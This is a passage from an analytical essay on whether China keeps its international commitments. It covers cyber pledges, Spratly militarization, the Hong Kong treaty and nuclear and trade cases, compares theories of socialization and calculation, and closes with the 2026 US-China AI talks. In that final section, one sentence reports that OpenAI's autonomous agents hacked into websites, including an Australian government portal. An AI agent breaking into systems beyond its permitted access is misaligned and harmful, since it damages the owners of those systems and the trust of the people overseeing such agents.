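China has denied nearly all of these accusations. Its foreign ministry called Mandiant's 2013 findings irresponsible and unprofessional, and after the APT10 charges it said the United States had invented the facts. China maintains that its government has never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets.

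China has been less consistent about Volt Typhoon. In 2024 a Chinese government cyber centre published reports claiming that American agencies had invented the group. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Chinese officials had hinted otherwise in a private meeting in December 2024, when they linked the infrastructure hacks to American support for Taiwan. The American participants took this as an indirect admission and a warning. The account relies on anonymous sources from one side.

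China also accuses the United States of hacking. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security said the US National Security Agency had broken into the centre that keeps China's official time. Like Volt Typhoon, that would be ordinary espionage or preparation for sabotage, which the pledge does not cover. The pledge is more relevant to a December 2024 accusation by China's national computer emergency centre that an American intelligence agency had stolen trade secrets from two Chinese organisations, one that designs advanced materials and one in smart energy. The centre later published some of the internet addresses the attackers had used, but it did not show that any American company received the secrets.

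## The Spratly Islands statement and the Hong Kong treaty

At the news conference where he made the cyber pledge, Xi Jinping also said that China "does not intend to pursue militarization" in the Spratly Islands. Critics of China cite that remark as a broken promise about as often as they cite the 1984 treaty with Britain on Hong Kong, although the remark was a sentence in a speech and the treaty was ratified. Outsiders could see most of what China did in both places, so the arguments are mainly about what it had promised.

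### What Xi said

By September 2015 China had turned seven Spratly reefs into artificial islands. Obama told reporters he had raised "significant concerns" about construction and militarization in disputed areas. According to the White House transcript, Xi then said that the South China Sea islands had been Chinese since ancient times. He added that China's construction in the Spratlys did "not target or impact any country", and ended that sentence with his statement on militarization.

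The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* reports that the statement surprised many American officials, which suggests that the two governments had not negotiated the wording. Xi did not define militarization or say how long his intention would last. Five months earlier, China's foreign ministry had said that the new islands would mainly serve civilian needs but also meet "necessary" defence needs, so Xi may have meant no more than that.

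Xi's remark covered only the Spratlys, and Xinhua's *China not to pursue militarization of Nansha Islands in South China Sea* (2015) reported it that way (Nansha is the Chinese name). Woody Island is in the Paracels, a different group farther north, though some critics said Xi had broken his word when China put anti-aircraft missiles there in early 2016.

### What appeared on the reefs

Much of the public evidence comes from satellite images studied by the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative, a CSIS project. On 12 July 2016 civilian planes landed on Subi and Mischief reefs for the first time. With the runway on Fiery Cross Reef, China then had three working runways in the Spratlys. The project had seen only one brief visit by a military aircraft, but China was building reinforced hangars for 24 fighters on each of the three reefs. By the end of the year the project had also found anti-aircraft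 guns, and probably short-range weapons for shooting down missiles, at every Chinese outpost in the Spratlys.

China then built shelters for missile launchers. The Japan Times (2017) reported eight on each of the three large reefs, with construction starting between late September and early November 2016. A few months later, Fiery Cross had 12 shelters with retractable roofs, and all three reefs had new radar towers, according to the Inquirer's *Beijing's South China Sea outposts nearly set for missile deployment*. IBTimes UK's *Satellite images reveal China has built new military facilities* summarises a similar Pentagon account of the hangars and weapons positions.

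In May 2018 CNBC, citing American intelligence, reported that China had installed anti-ship and anti-aircraft missiles on the three reefs. Military aircraft had also started using the reefs, and the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative expected fighters to follow because the hangars were identical to those on Woody Island. In March 2022 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the region, told the Associated Press that China had fully militarized the three islands with missiles, jamming equipment and fighter jets. China has since improved its radar and added vehicle-mounted jammers, according to Naval News' *China boosts surveillance over Spratly Islands, says US think tank* (2025).

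The claim about missiles relies more on American officials than the other claims do, because satellite images cannot show what is inside a closed shelter. But China did not deny the 2018 report, and its foreign ministry defended the deployment of "necessary national defence facilities".

### China's defence of the bases

China says the facilities are limited and defensive, that it built them on its own territory, and that American patrols made them necessary. A US destroyer sailed close to Subi Reef in October 2015, a month after Xi spoke. In 2016 China's foreign ministry compared the facilities with American defences in Hawaii. Other claimants have armed their islands too, and Reuters reported in August 2016 that Vietnam had moved rocket launchers to several of the Spratlys.

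The patrols might explain the missile shelters, which China started building a year later, but they do not explain the long runways. The Diplomat (2016) points out that China was plainly building airstrips before Xi made his statement. Xi also knew the patrols were coming, because Obama had just announced that American forces would keep operating wherever international law allowed. An anti-aircraft gun on a reef is fairly easy to call defensive, but an anti-ship missile with a range of hundreds of kilometres is not.

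The Diplomat called Xi's words "a pledge of sorts", a fair description of a statement too vague to be legally binding. China then militarized the islands, by any ordinary meaning of the word, after Xi had said it did not intend to. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows whether he was misleading Obama or changed his mind later. The episode is a good reason to distrust loose assurances from Beijing, but weak evidence about how China treats a text it has negotiated and signed.

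### The 2016 law of the sea award

China did have a binding obligation in the same waters. It ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1996. The Philippines brought an arbitration case against China under that treaty in January 2013, and China refused to take part. On 12 July 2016, the day of the landings on Subi and Mischief, the tribunal ruled almost entirely for the Philippines.

The tribunal held that China had no legal basis to claim historic rights to resources within its "nine-dash line", which encloses most of the South China Sea. It also found that no feature in the Spratlys entitles its owner to an exclusive economic zone, the belt of up to 200 nautical miles in which a coastal state controls fishing and drilling. Mischief Reef therefore lay in the Philippines' zone, and China had violated Philippine rights by building there. The tribunal did not decide who owns the islands,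 because the convention does not cover that question.

China's claims that the building work was civilian counted against it in this case. China had used its right under the convention to exclude disputes about military activities from arbitration, but the tribunal accepted Chinese leaders' consistent denials that the construction was military and ruled that the exclusion did not apply.

China calls the award "null and void". It argues that the real dispute was about sovereignty and sea boundaries, which the tribunal had no power to decide. But the convention lets a tribunal rule on its own jurisdiction, and this one had considered China's objections in a separate decision in 2015. The convention also makes an award final and binding on both parties, even if one of them does not take part, but it provides no means of enforcing the award.

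China has broken this commitment, as an independent tribunal found. China still occupies Mischief Reef. The tribunal also found that China was unlawfully keeping Filipino fishermen out of Scarborough Shoal. China let them return in late 2016, but as a gesture to a friendlier Philippine president, and later blocked them again. Other powers have also refused to accept such rulings. The United States rejected a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice on its support for rebels in Nicaragua, and has never joined the law of the sea convention.

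### The terms of the Hong Kong treaty

China and Britain signed the Joint Declaration on 19 December 1984. It provided for Britain to hand over Hong Kong on 1 July 1997. Paragraph 3, in the text kept by "The World and Japan" Database's *Joint Declaration of the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (1984), sets out China's policies for the city afterwards:

- Hong Kong would have "a high degree of autonomy" in everything except foreign affairs and defence.
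- It would have independent courts, including its own court of final appeal, and its laws would remain "basically unchanged".
- The law would protect freedoms including speech, the press, assembly and association.
- Hong Kong's own government would be responsible for public order.
- These policies would stay the same for 50 years, until 2047.

The treaty promised less about democracy than many people assume. It required an elected legislature but did not say who could vote or run for office. Beijing would appoint the chief executive, the head of Hong Kong's government, after local "elections or consultations". The aim of universal suffrage comes from the Basic Law, the Chinese statute that serves as Hong Kong's constitution.

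The treaty also has no enforcement clause. It set up a Joint Liaison Group, whose functions included consultations on implementation, according to Hong Kong's Constitutional and Mainland Affairs Bureau. The group closed at the start of 2000. Britain cannot take China to the International Court of Justice without China's consent.

### From observance to reversal

China broadly kept the treaty for most of its first two decades. Hong Kong's courts ruled against its government, its newspapers criticised Beijing, and crowds gathered every June to remember the people killed around Tiananmen Square in 1989. In 2003 the Hong Kong government withdrew a national security bill after about half a million people marched against it. Britain first alleged a serious breach in February 2016, over the removal of a Hong Kong bookseller, Lee Bo, to the mainland.

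On 30 June 2017 Lu Kang, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, appeared to dismiss the whole treaty. In the Reuters translation, quoted in Language Log's *Grammatical analysis versus accuracy of translation in international affairs*, he called it "a historical document" that "no longer has any practical significance". The ministry's own English version applied those words only to the arrangements for the transitional period. Ku (2017), in *Grammar Matters*, doubted that Lu had declared the entire treaty non-binding. But CGTN, the Chinese state television network, also gave the broad reading in *Sino-British Joint Declaration on HK 'no longer has realistic significance'*, reporting the remark much as Reuters did.

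The larger change followed the protests of 2019, which began over a bill to allow extradition to the mainland and became violent. On 30 June 2020 China's national legislature imposed a National Security Law, bypassing Hong Kong's legislature. The law created broad offences of secession, subversion, terrorism and collusion with foreign forces, with sentences of up to life in prison. It also set up a central government security office in Hong Kong and exempted it from the city's jurisdiction.

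In 2021 Beijing rewrote Hong Kong's election rules. A committee now vets every candidate, and nobody can challenge its decisions in court. Voters directly elect 20 of the 90 legislators, down from 35 of 70. Britain called this the third breach in nine months, after the security law and the removal of four opposition legislators, and declared China to be in a state of ongoing non-compliance.

China replies that every country protects its national security, that the security law restored order, and that Hong Kong had failed for 23 years to pass the security legislation the Basic Law requires. These are serious arguments for having such a law, but they don't explain why Beijing could write and enforce it when the treaty left public order to Hong Kong.

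| Promise in the treaty | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Free port, own currency and separate finances | Still in place | Kept |
| Public order left to Hong Kong | Beijing's own security office since 2020 | Kept for a time, then broken |
| Freedoms of speech, press and assembly | Prosecutions for slogans, articles and petitions | Kept for a time, then broken |
| Independent courts | Normal in most cases, but the chief executive chooses which judges may hear security cases | Disputed |
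| A legislature "constituted by elections" | Elections with vetted candidates | Kept on paper |

Britain is a party to the dispute, but others have reached similar conclusions. In 2022 the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, urged Hong Kong to repeal the security law. The EU found that the city's autonomy and freedoms continued to decline in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of deepening erosion of rights in Hong Kong*.

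### Whether the treaty still binds China

China's present argument is more careful than Lu's remark. In *Embassy Spokesperson on the UK's Six-monthly Report on Hong Kong* (2026), the Chinese Embassy in the UK says the treaty is "essentially about China's resumption of the exercise of sovereignty" and gives Britain no right to interfere. Chinese officials in Hong Kong told the South China Morning Post that Britain completed its role at the 1997 handover. On this view, paragraph 3 only announces Chinese policy, which now rests on China's constitution and the Basic Law.

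The wording gives China some support, because paragraph 3 begins with China's government declaring its own policies. But in paragraph 7 both governments "agree to implement the preceding declarations", and paragraph 8 makes the treaty and its annexes equally binding. China's promise runs to 2047, so it cannot have expired in 1997. States register their treaties at the United Nations, and the Hong Kong Government's *Joint Declaration* records that the two governments registered this agreement there on 12 June 1985. Zhu also argues in *China should honor its treaty obligations to Hong Kong* that China is still bound.

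As a party to the Hong Kong treaty, Britain may object if China breaks it, even though China is right that Britain has no power to govern or inspect Hong Kong.

### The latest British reports

The *Six-monthly report on Hong Kong* (2026), published in March by Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, counted 69 more national security arrests in 2025. After a fire killed at least 168 people that November, police arrested a student whose group had petitioned for an independent inquiry. The Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted to disband in December. The report also listed facts in Hong Kong's favour, including a jury's acquittal of seven people on terrorism charges.

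The next report came out on 22 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Pekín acusa a Londres de injerencia por críticas en informe sobre situación* (2026), the report highlights the 20-year sentence given in February to Jimmy Lai, a British citizen who founded the newspaper Apple Daily. It also describes new police powers to demand passwords and seize property in security cases. China lodged a diplomatic protest, and Hong Kong's government accused Britain of "slanders and smears" (HKSAR Government, 2026).

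On 6 November a British minister repeated in a written answer, UK Parliament's *Sino-British Joint Declaration* (2026), that China "remains in an ongoing state of non-compliance". Ten foreign ministries, including the American one, also invoked the treaty in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Statement on the sentencing of Joshua Wong*, after the activist received a further ten years in prison.

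### Open conduct and small penalties

China regards both the Spratlys and Hong Kong as its own territory, and its leaders treat control over such territory as a core interest. Keeping either commitment in full would have required China to limit that control. It accepted such limits in Hong Kong for about two decades, until the 2019 protests made them look dangerous to Beijing.

Better verification would have changed little, because satellites photographed the runways and hangars during construction, and China itself published the security law and the new election rules.

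The penalties were small compared with what China gained. Over the Spratlys, the United States withdrew China's invitation to a naval exercise in 2018 and restricted exports to 24 Chinese companies in 2020. Over Hong Kong, the United States ended the city's special trade treatment and sanctioned officials, including the chief executive. Britain suspended its extradition treaty with the city and opened a visa route that more than 150,000 people have used to leave. China says the visas break a promise Britain made in 1984. Most foreign businesses stayed. In 2025 the EU still ranked Hong Kong as the world's third-largest financial centre, and about 1,770 European companies were active there.

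## Socialization or calculation as explanations of the record

Small penalties may help explain why China broke its commitments over Hong Kong and the South China Sea. But China has also kept promises it could have broken with little penalty, such as its moratorium on nuclear tests, so scholars have looked for other explanations. One is socialization, in which taking part in international institutions changes what a state's officials want or regard as proper. Another is instrumental compliance, in which a state complies only while doing so serves its interests.

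### The nine cases compared

The table compares nine cases, with trade on two rows because China's WTO terms and its Phase One purchases turned out so differently. The cost entries are rough judgements of how much Beijing had to give up.

| Case | Legal form | Precision | Verification | Who had to act | Cost of complying | Penalty for breach | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear exports | Treaty and political pledges | Fairly high | None on exports | Nuclear ministry, state firms | Fairly high | US sanctions | Weapons help disputed to 1996, largely kept since; NSG rule broken |
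| Nuclear testing | Moratorium, unratified treaty | High, except for tiny tests | Seismic network, no inspections | Central government, army | High | None formal | Kept for large tests, disputed for small ones |
| Missile exports | Political pledges | High for whole missiles, lower for parts | None | State arms makers, private traders | Moderate | US sanctions | Largely kept for whole missiles, partly for parts |
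| Chemical weapons | Treaty | High | Declarations, inspections | Army, chemical firms | Low | Collective measures, UN referral | Kept where inspected, disputed on drugs and toxins |
| Biological weapons | Treaty | Low | None | Army | Unknown | UN complaint, subject to China's veto | Disputed |
| Trade: WTO terms | Treaty | High for tariffs, low for state firms | Trading partners, panels | Ministries, provinces, state firms | High, with large gains | Authorised retaliation | Kept on tariffs, broken or disputed elsewhere |
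| Trade: Phase One purchases | Bilateral agreement | Exact | Trade statistics | State and private buyers | High, with small gains | US tariffs | Broken |
| Cyber theft | Political pledge | Moderate | None agreed | Army, security ministry, contractors | Low at first | US sanctions | Kept for a time, in part |
| South China Sea | Loose statement, binding award | Low for the statement, high for the award | Satellites | Central government | High | Small | Statement not kept, award broken |
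| Hong Kong | Treaty | High on autonomy, low on elections | Open to view | Central government | Low until 2019, then high | Small | Mostly kept for a time, then partly broken |

China has generally complied better when an agreement required it to give up little, and no other feature goes with better compliance as often. It gave up little by joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it abandoned the commitments that would have limited its control over territory. Tariffs do not fit this pattern, though China gained a great deal in return for cutting them. Nuclear testing is a clearer exception, because China stopped without any obvious compensation.

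Whether a commitment is legally binding is a poor guide to whether China will keep it, because China broke a ratified treaty on Hong Kong and has kept a unilateral moratorium on large nuclear tests for 30 years. Exact terms did not guarantee compliance either, since China kept to its tariff ceilings but missed its purchase targets. Verification made China's conduct easier to judge, but satellite photographs of the building work in the Spratlys did not stop it.

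Nine cases are too few to show what causes compliance. The table has nearly as many features as cases, and the features tend to occur together. China had much to give up by keeping the territorial commitments and faced small penalties for breaking them, so either feature could explain why it broke them. The CWC is the only case with regular international inspections, but it also required China to give up little. Robert Williams of Brookings notes that international law partly reflects the distribution of power, which makes it hard to measure the law's own effect on a powerful state.

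Governments have quarrelled over all of these cases. A sample that included postal or civil aviation agreements would probably make China look more compliant and reveal less about why it complies.

### Johnston's case for socialization

The best-known argument for socialization comes from Alastair Iain Johnston, a political scientist at Harvard. Johnston, in *Social States*, studied China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. He wanted to explain why a government with a hard-headed view of power cooperated on matters that affected its relative military strength. He describes three ways in which an institution can change a newcomer's conduct:

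- Mimicry: officials copy the procedures and language of other delegations because they need a way to operate in an unfamiliar setting.
- Social influence: officials change their conduct to win approval or avoid criticism, without necessarily changing their beliefs.
- Persuasion: officials come to believe that the group's view is right.

Mimicry can have lasting effects even though it begins as a practical convenience. To take part in disarmament talks, China needed people who could read draft treaties and write position papers. Those people then had careers in arms control and a reason to argue for it at home.

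In a review of the book, Foot notes that Johnston counts conduct as socialization if it matches a group's values, even when beliefs have not changed. This makes his theory broader than the usual idea of socialization. It also makes it more like the calculation explanation, because an official who seeks praise is calculating too, though for status rather than money or weapons. Whether officials are persuaded or want approval still affects how long compliance should last. A persuaded official should continue to comply when nobody is watching, while one who wants approval needs an audience whose opinion he values.

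Johnston's most important case is the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which preserved a large American advantage in test data. Johnston argues that China accepted this military disadvantage, without a material reward or a serious threat of punishment, because its leaders did not want to be seen obstructing a treaty that most of the world supported.

His evidence has limits. Olson (2012), reviewing the book in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that it relies heavily on anonymous interviews with Chinese, American and Canadian officials between 1996 and 2001. Chinese officials had reason to describe their country's motives as principled. Olson also mentions that China refused to sign the 1997 treaty banning landmines, although many governments and campaigners supported the treaty. The Chinese army wanted to keep its mines, and it prevailed.

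In *Beyond Compliance*, the Australian scholar Ann Kent (2007) examined China's dealings with bodies including the Conference on Disarmament, the International Monetary Fund and the UN Environment Programme. She found that China's compliance had generally improved since it entered the UN system in 1971, and concluded that engagement gradually socializes states that begin as outsiders. As Bath explains in a review, Kent covers cooperation as well as compliance, so she credits China for helping an institution work and for obeying its rules.

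The improvement Kent describes did occur in the period she covers, when China joined most of the main weapons and trade agreements. But China was also growing richer and trading more, so it had more to gain from membership. Socialization and calculation explain a rising trend equally well unless there is a case in which they predict different behavior.

### Why China signed the test ban

The CTBT is a weaker case of this kind than it first appears, because China gave up less by accepting it. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, notes that China carried out one or two tests a year during the negotiations because it "was not ready to stop". Russia, France and the United States had declared moratoria by 1992, though France broke its own to carry out six final tests. China thus completed a series of tests before it gave up testing. Arnett, of the Stockholm International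 Peace Research Institute, calls China's acceptance of the treaty a watershed in its arms control policy, and observes that by then improving missiles and other delivery systems had become more important than improving warheads.

China may also have received a reward for signing. *Chinese nuclear threat is real*, a 1999 column in The Japan Times, cites a New York Times report that US Defense Secretary William Perry, in Beijing in 1994, offered China technology for simulating nuclear tests on computers if it signed. The account is second-hand, and the column does not show that China received the technology. If it did, Johnston's claim that China got no material reward would be wrong.

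*China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a paper sympathetic to Beijing from Stanford's CISAC, gives several motives. China wished to "meet the trend of the modern world", needed a peaceful setting for economic growth, and already had a nuclear force good enough for self-defence. The first motive fits social influence and the other two fit calculation, but none of them required Chinese leaders to believe that testing was wrong.

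The same account supports a harsher interpretation, that Beijing signs agreements to bind others. China insisted that the test-ban treaty enter into force only after every state able to test had joined, including India, Israel and Pakistan. It also held out over possible abuses of on-site inspections. According to The Strategist's *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, India proposed that 65 ratifications should be enough, as in the CWC. The article blames China's stubbornness for the treaty's failure to enter into force. China's insistence could have bound its rival India, but it helped keep the treaty out of force, so nobody can demand an inspection at Lop Nur, China's test site.

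This interpretation resembles a complaint by Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, quoted by Gallagher, that China is "free-riding at the world's expense". But the interpretation explains China's negotiating demands better than its later conduct. India never signed the treaty, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in May 1998. If China had stopped testing mainly to restrain its neighbours, those tests gave it a reason to resume. It did not openly do so, although its restraint still helped to discourage American and Russian tests.

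Social influence probably affected China's decision to sign the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, when refusal would have left it almost alone among the nuclear powers. The evidence that China was persuaded of the treaty's merits is weaker. China had also reduced the military disadvantage of a ban by testing before it signed, so the case does not prove that concern for reputation alone can make China accept a serious disadvantage.

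### Why high compliance can mislead

The main challenge to optimistic studies of compliance concerns treaties in general, not China in particular. In the early 1990s, some legal scholars and political scientists argued that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. They attributed most breaches to vague texts, weak administration or changes nobody could control, and recommended technical help and dispute resolution rather than punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but question what it proves.

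"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" argues that a high compliance rate may show only that the treaties require little. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break. The paper compares this to judging school orchestras by counting wrong notes, since an orchestra that has lost most of its rehearsals may make as few mistakes as a well-funded one because it has switched to easier music. The important measure is a treaty's depth, or how much it changes what states do.

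Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper commitments need stronger enforcement. Suppose each side gains B in every period that both comply, compared with having no treaty, and that a cheat gains an extra T before the other side reacts. If the victim then suspends the treaty for n periods, cheating does not pay as long as:

T ≤ B × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here δ is the value a state puts on a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. With the paper's value of 0.95, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a two-period suspension and 19 for a permanent one. As a treaty requires larger tariff cuts, the temptation T grows faster than the benefit B, so the threatened suspension must be longer. In the paper's example, where tariffs start at 100%, a two-period suspension can support a cut of 5%, and the threat of ending the treaty permanently can support a cut of at most about 37%.

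Downs and colleagues find that many American arms control treaties were shallow. SALT II, signed with the Soviet Union in 1979, let both sides carry out much of what they already planned and would have allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and it was violated many times. Japan cheated systematically, but two American aircraft carriers were also about 3,000 tons over the limit. China is therefore not the only country to find ambitious commitments difficult.

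Several of China's best results look shallow by this standard. Its declared chemical weapons programme was small, and Chinese hacking of American companies was already falling when Xi made the cyber pledge. The Phase One rule changes were those left after China struck out the parts of the draft it disliked.

The argument becomes circular if anyone calls a promise shallow only because China kept it. Downs and colleagues suggest avoiding this by comparing what a treaty requires with what states were already doing, or moving towards, when they signed it. By that test the CTBT was fairly deep for China, which had been testing every year. The WTO terms were deep in some sectors, such as cars, although China had already been lowering tariffs through the 1990s. The WTO also supports the theory because its members gave it stronger penalties than its predecessor when they agreed to deeper cuts in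 trade barriers.

Downs and colleagues also admit that some deep arms treaties, including the 1991 agreement to cut American and Soviet strategic weapons, provided for little enforcement. They suggest that the collapse of the Soviet system made those cuts easier than they looked. They may be right, but the example shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth, even in hindsight.

### Medeiros on American pressure

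Evan Medeiros, who later advised President Obama on Asia, studied how China came to limit its nuclear and missile exports. In *Reluctant Restraint*, he credits American diplomacy with a "significant and enduring role" in the change. His earlier doctoral thesis, *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (2002), explains how American diplomatic pressure worked.

The United States offered China trade, technology and better political relations, and threatened sanctions over Chinese sales that Washington opposed. In 1997, for example, Chinese leaders wanted a "constructive strategic partnership" with Washington and agreed to ban future nuclear trade with Iran, although the NPT would have permitted such trade under safeguards. This is good evidence for calculation, because the promise went beyond what the treaty required and China got something in return.

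Medeiros finds that the United States mostly accelerated or widened changes already under way, and less often forced China to do something it resisted. The results depended on whether Chinese officials accepted the rule, whether their agencies could carry it out, and how China ranked its foreign policy goals. He considers acceptance the most important of these for lasting change.

Medeiros compares China's nuclear and missile exports. Chinese officials gradually came to see the spread of nuclear weapons as a danger to China, and China tightened its controls on nuclear exports. Few of these officials accepted the Missile Technology Control Regime as a legitimate international rule. They tended to treat promises to limit missile exports as bargaining chips and linked them to American arms sales to Taiwan. In 2002, Medeiros warned that China might back away from its missile commitments and that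 American sanctions were losing their economic effect as China grew.

Comparing China's nuclear and missile exports is useful because both involved many of the same governments and some of the same buyers. The comparison does not isolate the effect of belief, however, because Pakistan's nuclear weapons worried more countries than its missiles did, and Chinese companies had more to sell in missile parts than in nuclear goods. Medeiros also found that pressure could backfire. When American missile defence plans seemed to threaten China's deterrent, Beijing went back on some missile commitments and lost interest in new arms control proposals.

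### When costs rose or pressure lifted

If calculation explains China's conduct, compliance should weaken when it becomes more burdensome or when a threatened penalty loses its force, and prohibited activity should move to where others are less likely to see it. If persuasion has changed officials' views, compliance should continue in private and even when it becomes somewhat harder. Social influence falls between the two, since the compliance it produces should last as long as China cares what its audience thinks.

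Hong Kong is the clearest case of compliance becoming more burdensome for China, since two decades of practice did not produce a commitment strong enough to survive the 2019 protests. A defender of socialization can answer that after the Joint Liaison Group closed in 2000, no institution brought Chinese officials into regular contact with foreign colleagues over Hong Kong. That explains why socialization failed there, but it also limits the theory to issues that have such institutions.

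Commercial hacking returned after American tariffs had weakened the threat of sanctions, which is also consistent with calculation, as is the apparent shift from army hackers to the more elusive Ministry of State Security. Chinese companies kept selling missile components after Washington waived sanctions in 2000, much as Medeiros had feared.

Calculation explains China's nuclear exports less well. American economic leverage over China declined after 2001, yet official American sources indicate that the Chinese government did not resume direct help to Pakistan's weapons programme. Chinese officials may have come to regard such help as wrong or dangerous, but Pakistan also needed less of it after testing its own weapons. China kept selling Pakistan reactors in breach of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules, so any change in its views extended to weapons help but not to all the rules that other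 suppliers wanted.

China's conduct at the WTO is also hard to explain as narrow calculation. China joined the interim arrangement for appeals when it could have kept the power to block any ruling it disliked. The habits of its trade lawyers may have influenced that decision, but China is also the world's largest exporter of goods and benefits from holding other governments to the rules. Its restraint depended on reciprocity, since it appealed to the empty Appellate Body when a panel ruled for the United States, which was outside the arrangement.

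It is unclear whether socialization or calculation better explains China's record on nuclear testing. The military value of testing has probably grown as China has built more warheads, yet nobody has identified a large Chinese test since 1996. That favours socialization, unless China refrains because it expects that other countries would then test too. If the United States resumed explosive tests, a China guided only by calculation would probably follow quickly. Hesitation would suggest that China had come to value the rule against testing to some extent for its own sake, although if the alleged 2020 test took place, China was already breaking that rule in secret.

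Calculation explains more of the cases than socialization does, especially if it includes concern for reputation and the long-term value of trade rules, but that broad definition also makes the explanation difficult to disprove. Socialization adds the most to explanations of China's record on nuclear exports and testing, where Chinese specialists had years of contact with foreign colleagues and China's conduct changed more than immediate pressure can easily explain.

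### Weak control over firms and provinces

Both readings treat China as a single actor that decides whether to comply. A third account starts with divisions inside the country. *Domestic Politics, China's Rise, and the Future of the Liberal International Order* (Weiss and Wallace 2021) explains China's approach to different international issues by their centrality and heterogeneity. Centrality is how closely leaders connect an issue with the survival of their rule, and heterogeneity is how far groups inside China disagree about it.

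They expect leaders to resist foreign demands, and act alone if necessary, when an issue is central. They expect problems carrying out an agreement when domestic groups disagree, because ministries, local governments and companies can obstruct or reinterpret it.

Climate policy shows how an issue's centrality can change. At the 2009 Copenhagen summit, China resisted limits on carbon emissions because it feared slower growth. Smog then became a public scandal, partly because the US embassy published hourly readings of Beijing's air. Coal was a major source of both smog and carbon emissions, and in 2014 Xi promised that China's emissions would stop growing by 2030. When the economy slowed in 2018, officials loosened controls on industrial pollution. Weiss and Wallace attribute these changes mainly to domestic priorities and give foreign norms a smaller role.

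Among the nine cases, centrality fits the territorial ones. Leaders saw control of Hong Kong and the islands as part of their claim to rule, and they faced little organised opposition inside China. Heterogeneity fits provincial subsidies, sales of missile parts, and piracy, where Andrew Mertha found that local officials had different interests from Beijing.

The worst breaches are hard to blame on weak control, because the central government itself wrote the Hong Kong security law and built hangars for fighter jets on Mischief Reef. Weak control is also a better excuse for breaching a new commitment than an old one. Medeiros argues that agencies can become able to enforce export rules if leaders give them a clear order and enough time. That makes China's claim of ignorance about the ring magnets in 1996 easier to accept than its failure to stop Li Fangwei two decades later.

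### China under Xi

Johnston's evidence ends at about 2000 and Kent's book appeared in 2007, both before Xi became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012. The optimistic studies therefore describe a weaker China that was seeking WTO membership, foreign technology and a better reputation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. Even if they were right about that period, their findings may not hold for a government with more power and less need for approval.

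Several of the clearest breaches have come under Xi, including the rejection of the 2016 law of the sea award, the changes in Hong Kong and the failure to make the Phase One purchases. But China's record also had problems before him. The sales of M-11 missiles and ring magnets and the worst of the copyright piracy date from the 1990s, and China shut out foreign card companies for years before he took office. On weapons exports, the government's direct conduct appears to be better now than in the 1990s.

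The type of breach has changed more clearly than the number of breaches. Earlier disputes often concerned sales that Beijing denied or blamed on companies. Under Xi, the central government has openly overridden commitments that conflicted with its control of territory and politics. This change fits the idea of centrality. The third account is weaker, because sales of missile parts have continued even though Xi has strengthened the Party's authority over officials and firms.

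Johnston (2019), in *China in a World of Orders*, argues that China faces separate international orders for trade, arms, human rights and other subjects, rather than a single order to accept or reject. China supports some, opposes others and partly supports the rest. This fits the uneven grades in the table better than a general account of improvement or decline. *Pathways to socialisation* (2022) adds that influence can run in both directions. As China gains power inside institutions, it can change what other members regard as proper, and its conduct may then match the rules because the rules have changed.

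More recent writing suggests the conditions for socialization have worsened. China Books Review (2026) describes Chinese thinkers who expect a long period of disorder, in line with Xi's phrase "great changes unseen in a century". They focus on how China can survive the disorder and strengthen its position. Officials who share this outlook would have less reason to value the approval of institutions they think will weaken.

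American conduct could have the same effect. The Loop's *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control* notes that Washington accused China of a secret nuclear test within days of the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expiring, and asks what the United States gains from the timing. Public criticism works as social influence only if the target cares what the critic thinks of it. Chinese officials who regard the accusation as a bargaining move have little reason to feel shamed by it.

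## What the record predicts for a frontier AI agreement

Amid this suspicion, China and the United States have begun making promises to each other about AI. So far these resemble the loosest promises in China's record, since none limits what either country may build or lets one side check on the other.

### Where the talks stand

President Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start the talks, and the two teams met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. They do not appear to have held a second round. The main result of that period was the leaders' November 2024 statement that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons.

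The talks resumed under President Trump. After he visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents, and China accepted within a week. Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

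The resulting text is very short. In *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), the two sides agree to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", to meet again in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The American version is nearly identical, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use that term, but the Chinese text says "AI" throughout.

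The channel was still not working in mid-November, and officials were relying on direct contact between senior figures, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The governments had also not said what counts as an incident. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether it would include a stolen model, a break-in that used AI or a market crash. The governments need a working channel. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and a Chinese ministry that found such an agent in its network would want to know quickly whether it was under attack. But a government can comply with an agreement to set up a hotline without sharing useful information over it.

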